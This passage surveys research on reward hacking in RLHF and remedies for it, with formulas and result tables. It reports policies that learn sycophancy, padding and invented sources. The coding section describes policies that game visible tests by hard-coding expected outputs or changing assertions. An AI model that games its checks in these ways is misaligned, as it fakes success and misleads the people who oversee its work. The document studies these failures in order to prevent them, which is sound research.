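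Early stopping needs a signal other than the proxy score, which keeps rising after true reward has peaked. Developers can have people or a stronger model judge the policy's outputs at intervals, or use earlier runs to estimate the KL divergence at which quality peaks. The estimate may not hold for another reward model, because small changes in the fitted coefficients can shift the peak a long way.

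A penalty requires no evaluator during training, but someone has to choose its strength. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a penalty weight of 0.2 prevented over-optimisation against a single reward model trained on noisy labels, but the final gold score was significantly lower. Neither a penalty nor early stopping gives the policy new information about quality, so at best they preserve the highest true reward the run would have reached anyway.

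### Reward shaping

Reward shaping changes the score before PPO uses it and leaves the reward model alone. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference As Reward (PAR). It compares the score of the policy's answer with that of a reference answer to the same prompt:

training reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the training reward is the probability that a rater would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer, according to the reward model. Increasing the policy's lead in score from 0 to 1 point adds 0.23 to the training reward, but increasing it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. Extreme scores therefore bring little extra reward, and a heavy-tailed error can't produce an enormous reward. A bounded reward is also easier for PPO's value function to predict, which keeps updates more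 stable.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO. DeepSeek-V3 then compared its answers with those of the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The table shows length-controlled win rates for PAR and two of the seven other remedies in the study:

| | After one pass over the prompts | Best checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 50.0% | 50.0% |
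| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Rewards rescaled by their running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| One reward model made by averaging the weights of five | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR's final policy slightly outperformed its "best" checkpoint because the researchers chose that checkpoint on a different test set. Ordinary PPO's best checkpoint was as good as PAR's, but its final policy had collapsed. With PAR, it therefore matters less exactly when training stops, which is useful when frequent evaluation is expensive. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR doesn't improve peak performance, and they expect reward hacking to appear if training continues long enough.

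The peak doesn't rise because PAR's formula always turns a higher score into a higher training reward, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. If the reward model scores an invented source above a real one, the invented one still gets the higher reward under PAR.

### Giving less weight to fragile judgements

A reward model error that flips the sign of an answer's advantage pushes the policy the wrong way. SignCert-PO, the method Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates how easily each sign could flip and reduces the influence of answers with fragile signs.

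A reward model's last layer multiplies a list of internal features h by a list of weights w and adds a constant. In a group of answers to the same prompt, the advantage is the answer's score minus the group's average, so

advantage = w · (h − average h)

If the weights change by a vector of length τ, the advantage changes by at most τ times the length of (h − average h). The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

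Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − average h‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how much error in the weights to allow for. Suppose two answers both score 0.4 above average, but the first answer's features are 2 units from the group's average and the second's are 8 units away. Δ is then 0.4/2 = 0.2 for the first and 0.4/8 = 0.05 for the second. With ε = 0.1, the first answer keeps half its advantage. The second gets a multiplier of −1, so training makes it less likely even though it scored above average.

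Ono and colleagues tested this with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the trained policy's answers to reference answers written by people:

| | Starting model | Dr.GRPO | Ensemble of three reward models | SignCert-PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
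| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The gains were large where ordinary training worked badly and small or absent elsewhere. Another remedy, behaviour-supported regularisation, did better on the second row, at 78.3%.

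Unlike PAR, SignCert-PO did better than ideal early stopping would have. For summaries with Pythia 1B, the gold reward under Dr.GRPO peaked at around 100 nats and then fell, and even the peak was below SignCert-PO's final gold reward. The policy can therefore gain more true reward from the same preference data if training ignores or reverses the least reliable updates. This brings the policy closer to the ceiling but doesn't enable the reward model to detect anything new. If the reward model overrates an answer by a wide margin and the answer's features are similar to those of its group, the answer keeps nearly all of its undeserved advantage.

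SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. When the penalty was very weak, gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO. Ono and colleagues also used the gold model to choose every method's settings, which a developer without a trustworthy judge couldn't do.

### Conservative training beforehand

DPO also has a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Developers sometimes use DPO before a round of reinforcement learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a strong penalty at that stage makes later reward hacking more likely, contrary to what one might expect.

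The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-14B with DPO at penalty strengths of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each copy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the proxy reward. The true reward was the share of correct final answers. To measure damage, they divided each reward by its starting value, subtracted the true reward from the proxy, and added up the difference over the steps where it was positive. The damage score rose with penalty strength, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

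This is weak evidence. Even if the penalty had no effect, three damage scores would fall in this order one time in six. The difference between the two rewards was mostly negative, meaning the proxy reward had grown less than the true reward, each relative to its starting value. Under the weakest penalty, the difference fell as low as −3 million, probably because a starting value was at or near zero. The second stage of training also used a KL penalty that depended on the DPO setting, so the copies differed in more than their earlier training.

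The mechanism Sahoo and colleagues propose also has problems. They argue that a strong DPO penalty makes a policy's answers less varied and so easier to push into blind spots. But in their derivation variety increases with the penalty, and the variety they measured was almost identical in all three copies. The study is a reason to test the assumption that early conservatism protects against later hacking, but it doesn't show that early conservatism does harm.

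### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. Taking the average is the simplest way to combine the scores, but one badly mistaken model can still raise it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested two more cautious rules:

worst-case score = the lowest score that any member gives

mean-minus-spread score = average score − c · variance of the scores

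The constant c sets how much disagreement costs. An invented example with three reward models and c = 0.5 shows what the rules can and can't do:

| | Scores | Average | Worst case | Mean minus spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 3.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Bad answer that fools all three | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

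Both cautious rules reject the answer that fools one model, but neither helps when all the models make the same mistake.

The 2023 experiments used five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The cautious rules showed no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500. Under PPO, they reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no visible loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong to prevent it.

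Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) also found, in *Helping or Herding?*, that ensembles outperformed single reward models, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member made similar errors.

The two results are compatible. Suppose that true reward has a variance of 1, and each reward model has an error with a variance of 0.36 that all members share and another with a variance of 0.64 that is its own. The error of the average of m scores then has a variance of

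0.36 + 0.64/m

The correlation between score and true reward is 0.71 with one reward model and 0.82 with an ensemble of five. The ensemble raises the ceiling by removing the models' individual errors, but the error they share limits the correlation to 0.86, however many models are added. Wrong labels probably increase the individual errors, which would explain why the 2023 gains were largest with noisy data.

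*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the best policy for the members' average reward. If the members have no systematic bias, this is the policy the true reward would have produced. If they share a bias, the policy converges to a biased one, which limits how much gold reward the ensemble can recover.

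Later comparisons have been less favourable to ensembles. In Ono and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the ensemble did worse than ordinary training at every model size. Its members were smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size comparable, but using larger members didn't help for Pythia 1B.

### Sparse reward models

A single reward model can also be built to rely on fewer features. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* represents each answer as a list of non-negative factors, most of them close to zero, and multiplies them by shared weights that are also pushed towards small values. This is meant to remove factors that don't consistently help explain the labels. The factors and weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, so the model can represent its uncertainty.

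If this works, the reward model can better distinguish quality from style, which raises the quality ceiling. The paper reports substantially less over-optimisation and better results than strong baselines on unfamiliar data. However, favouring few factors doesn't identify which ones are misleading. If longer answers consistently win in the training data, length explains the labels well, and the reward model may keep using it.

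### Retraining on fresh answers

Retraining deals with unfamiliar answers directly. After a round of optimisation, people compare answers from the current policy, and developers train a new reward model that includes those comparisons. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose that k rounds share a total distance d equally, where distance is the square root of the KL divergence. Each round then covers d/k and adds

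(d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k))

to the gold score. Adding up k such rounds gives

gold score = d · (α − β·log d) + βd·log k

The extra term, βd·log k, is the benefit of retraining. The α term doesn't change, so under Gao and colleagues' interpretation, retraining doesn't reduce errors that act as random noise.

The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. Under these assumptions, each new reward model lets the policy repeat the first round's gain. With the earlier invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the maximum gold score would be 1.48 after one round and 5.91 after four. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

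Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions per round. Over-optimisation generally shrank from one round to the next, as the formula suggests. But for most methods the gains became smaller after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four with every method tested. The assumption that each round can repeat the first one's gain therefore looks wrong. The test is loose, because the rounds didn't divide a fixed distance equally, and in some runs each round restarted from the original policy, so the distances didn't accumulate across rounds.

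Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. Part of the advantage may come from having more data. Training the reward model also takes more compute with every round.

Results also depend on which policy each round starts from. Restarting from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if that round had over-optimised them, even with a better reward model.

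Retraining raises the ceiling because the fresh comparisons contain information the old reward model lacked about the answers the policy now gives. It can't correct the raters' own mistakes. Correcting those often requires better conditions or tools for rating.

### A reward model that follows the policy

Collecting new comparisons throughout training is expensive. Huang and colleagues designed a method called R2M that updates the reward model continuously without any. It repeats these steps:

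1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the system saves the policy's internal representations of them.
2. An added attention layer combines these with the reward model's own representation of each answer, and the reward model scores the result. The policy's contribution starts at zero and grows during training.
3. After the policy update, the system treats the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trains the reward model on these pairs.

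To limit computation, only the attention layer and the final scoring layer change. A second term in the training objective spreads out the scores within each group, because nearly equal scores give the policy little to learn from.

R2M raised the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%, and a smaller policy's win rate on summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%. In the Llama experiment, the reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which an AI judge had labeled, rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

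A reward model can improve by learning from its own rankings, apparently because the policy's internal representations supply information it lacks. When Huang and colleagues replaced those representations with random noise, the AlpacaEval win rate was only 25.4%. When they updated just the scoring layer, without the policy's representations, it was 31.0%. This fits the idea behind weak-to-strong generalisation, that a pretrained model already contains much information about quality that the labels don't capture.

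The higher accuracy suggests that R2M raises the ceiling, at least on familiar answers. But the loop could also strengthen a blind spot. If an answer with an invented source gets the highest score in its group, the next update uses it as an example of a good answer. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on a fixed test set, so their results don't show how accurately the reward model scored answers the policy wrote late in training.

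### Reward auditing

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for blind spots before the main training run. The method uses PPO to train an attacking policy to seek high scores from a frozen reward model. At the same time, it trains an auditor, a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal representation of an answer to estimate the probability that its score is deserved. The attacker also earns reward for fooling the auditor, so each has to adapt to the other.

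The auditor needs examples of genuine answers and of exploits. For the genuine answers, Beigi and colleagues use human-preferred ones that they check against a task-specific measure. For the exploits, they select attacker answers that outscore the preferred answer but differ from the rejected one in an unusual way. They judge what is unusual by comparing this difference, inside the reward model, with the difference between the preferred and rejected answers.

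During the main run, the auditor's estimate A reduces the reward:

reward = r(x, y) · A^γ

With γ = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.71 if A is 0.89, but only 0.04 if A is 0.21. These values of A were the auditor's average estimates for genuine answers and exploits, respectively, in a test where the reward model scored the two groups almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89. The formula only makes sense for positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a small positive number would raise it.

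The results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters were as follows:

| | Sycophantic answers | Helpfulness | Programs that gamed the tests | Programs that passed held-out tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
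| Reward model retrained on the attacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced sycophancy but also removed much of the gain in helpfulness. The auditor removed most of the increase in sycophancy and kept nearly all of the helpfulness gain. It probably does better because it recovers a distinction that is present inside the reward model but lost when the last layer reduces everything to one number. Recovering that distinction raises the quality ceiling without new human comparisons, although the checks on genuine answers add some outside information.

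The method is less reliable against exploits unlike those it was trained on. When tested on other tasks, an auditor trained on sycophancy cut the length of padded answers from 347 to 178 tokens, but reduced the gaming of code tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%.

Beigi and colleagues say the retrained reward model had a weaker result because retraining is a one-time repair that the policy can eventually get around. But the auditor also stays frozen during the main run, so the policy could eventually get around it too. The auditor also needs access to the reward model's internals, and Beigi and colleagues don't expect it to catch failures that come from the preference data. If raters consistently liked a persuasive falsehood, the auditor would learn to treat it as genuine.

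### Automatic checks in place of a reward model

Where a program can verify an answer, developers can do without a learned reward model. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The rules compared final answers with known solutions or ran code against tests. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-R1*, the company avoided neural reward models at this stage because the policy might hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would take extra computing resources and complicate the process.

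DeepSeek still used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in DeepSeek-R1, where no rule could decide which answer was better. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, it used a form of early stopping, adding these preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

An automatic check can raise the ceiling a great deal for mathematics problems with known solutions. It separates right from wrong final answers even when the wrong one is persuasive enough to fool raters, and its accuracy doesn't fall as the policy's style changes. But it can't distinguish answers by qualities it doesn't test. Fu and colleagues cite a finding that models sometimes reach correct mathematical answers through unsound reasoning, and a check of the final answer would give those solutions full reward.

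Tests for code leave larger gaps. In the programming task of Beigi and colleagues, the policy could see the tests, and ordinary PPO led it to game them in more than half of its programs. It could write the expected outputs directly into the program or change the tests' assertions. A reward based only on passing those tests would reinforce the same tricks. Hidden tests and write-protected test files would block both, but a wrong program could still pass if no test covered the case where it fails. For example, when Wen and colleagues used two easy tests as the reward, training barely improved the programs' correctness.
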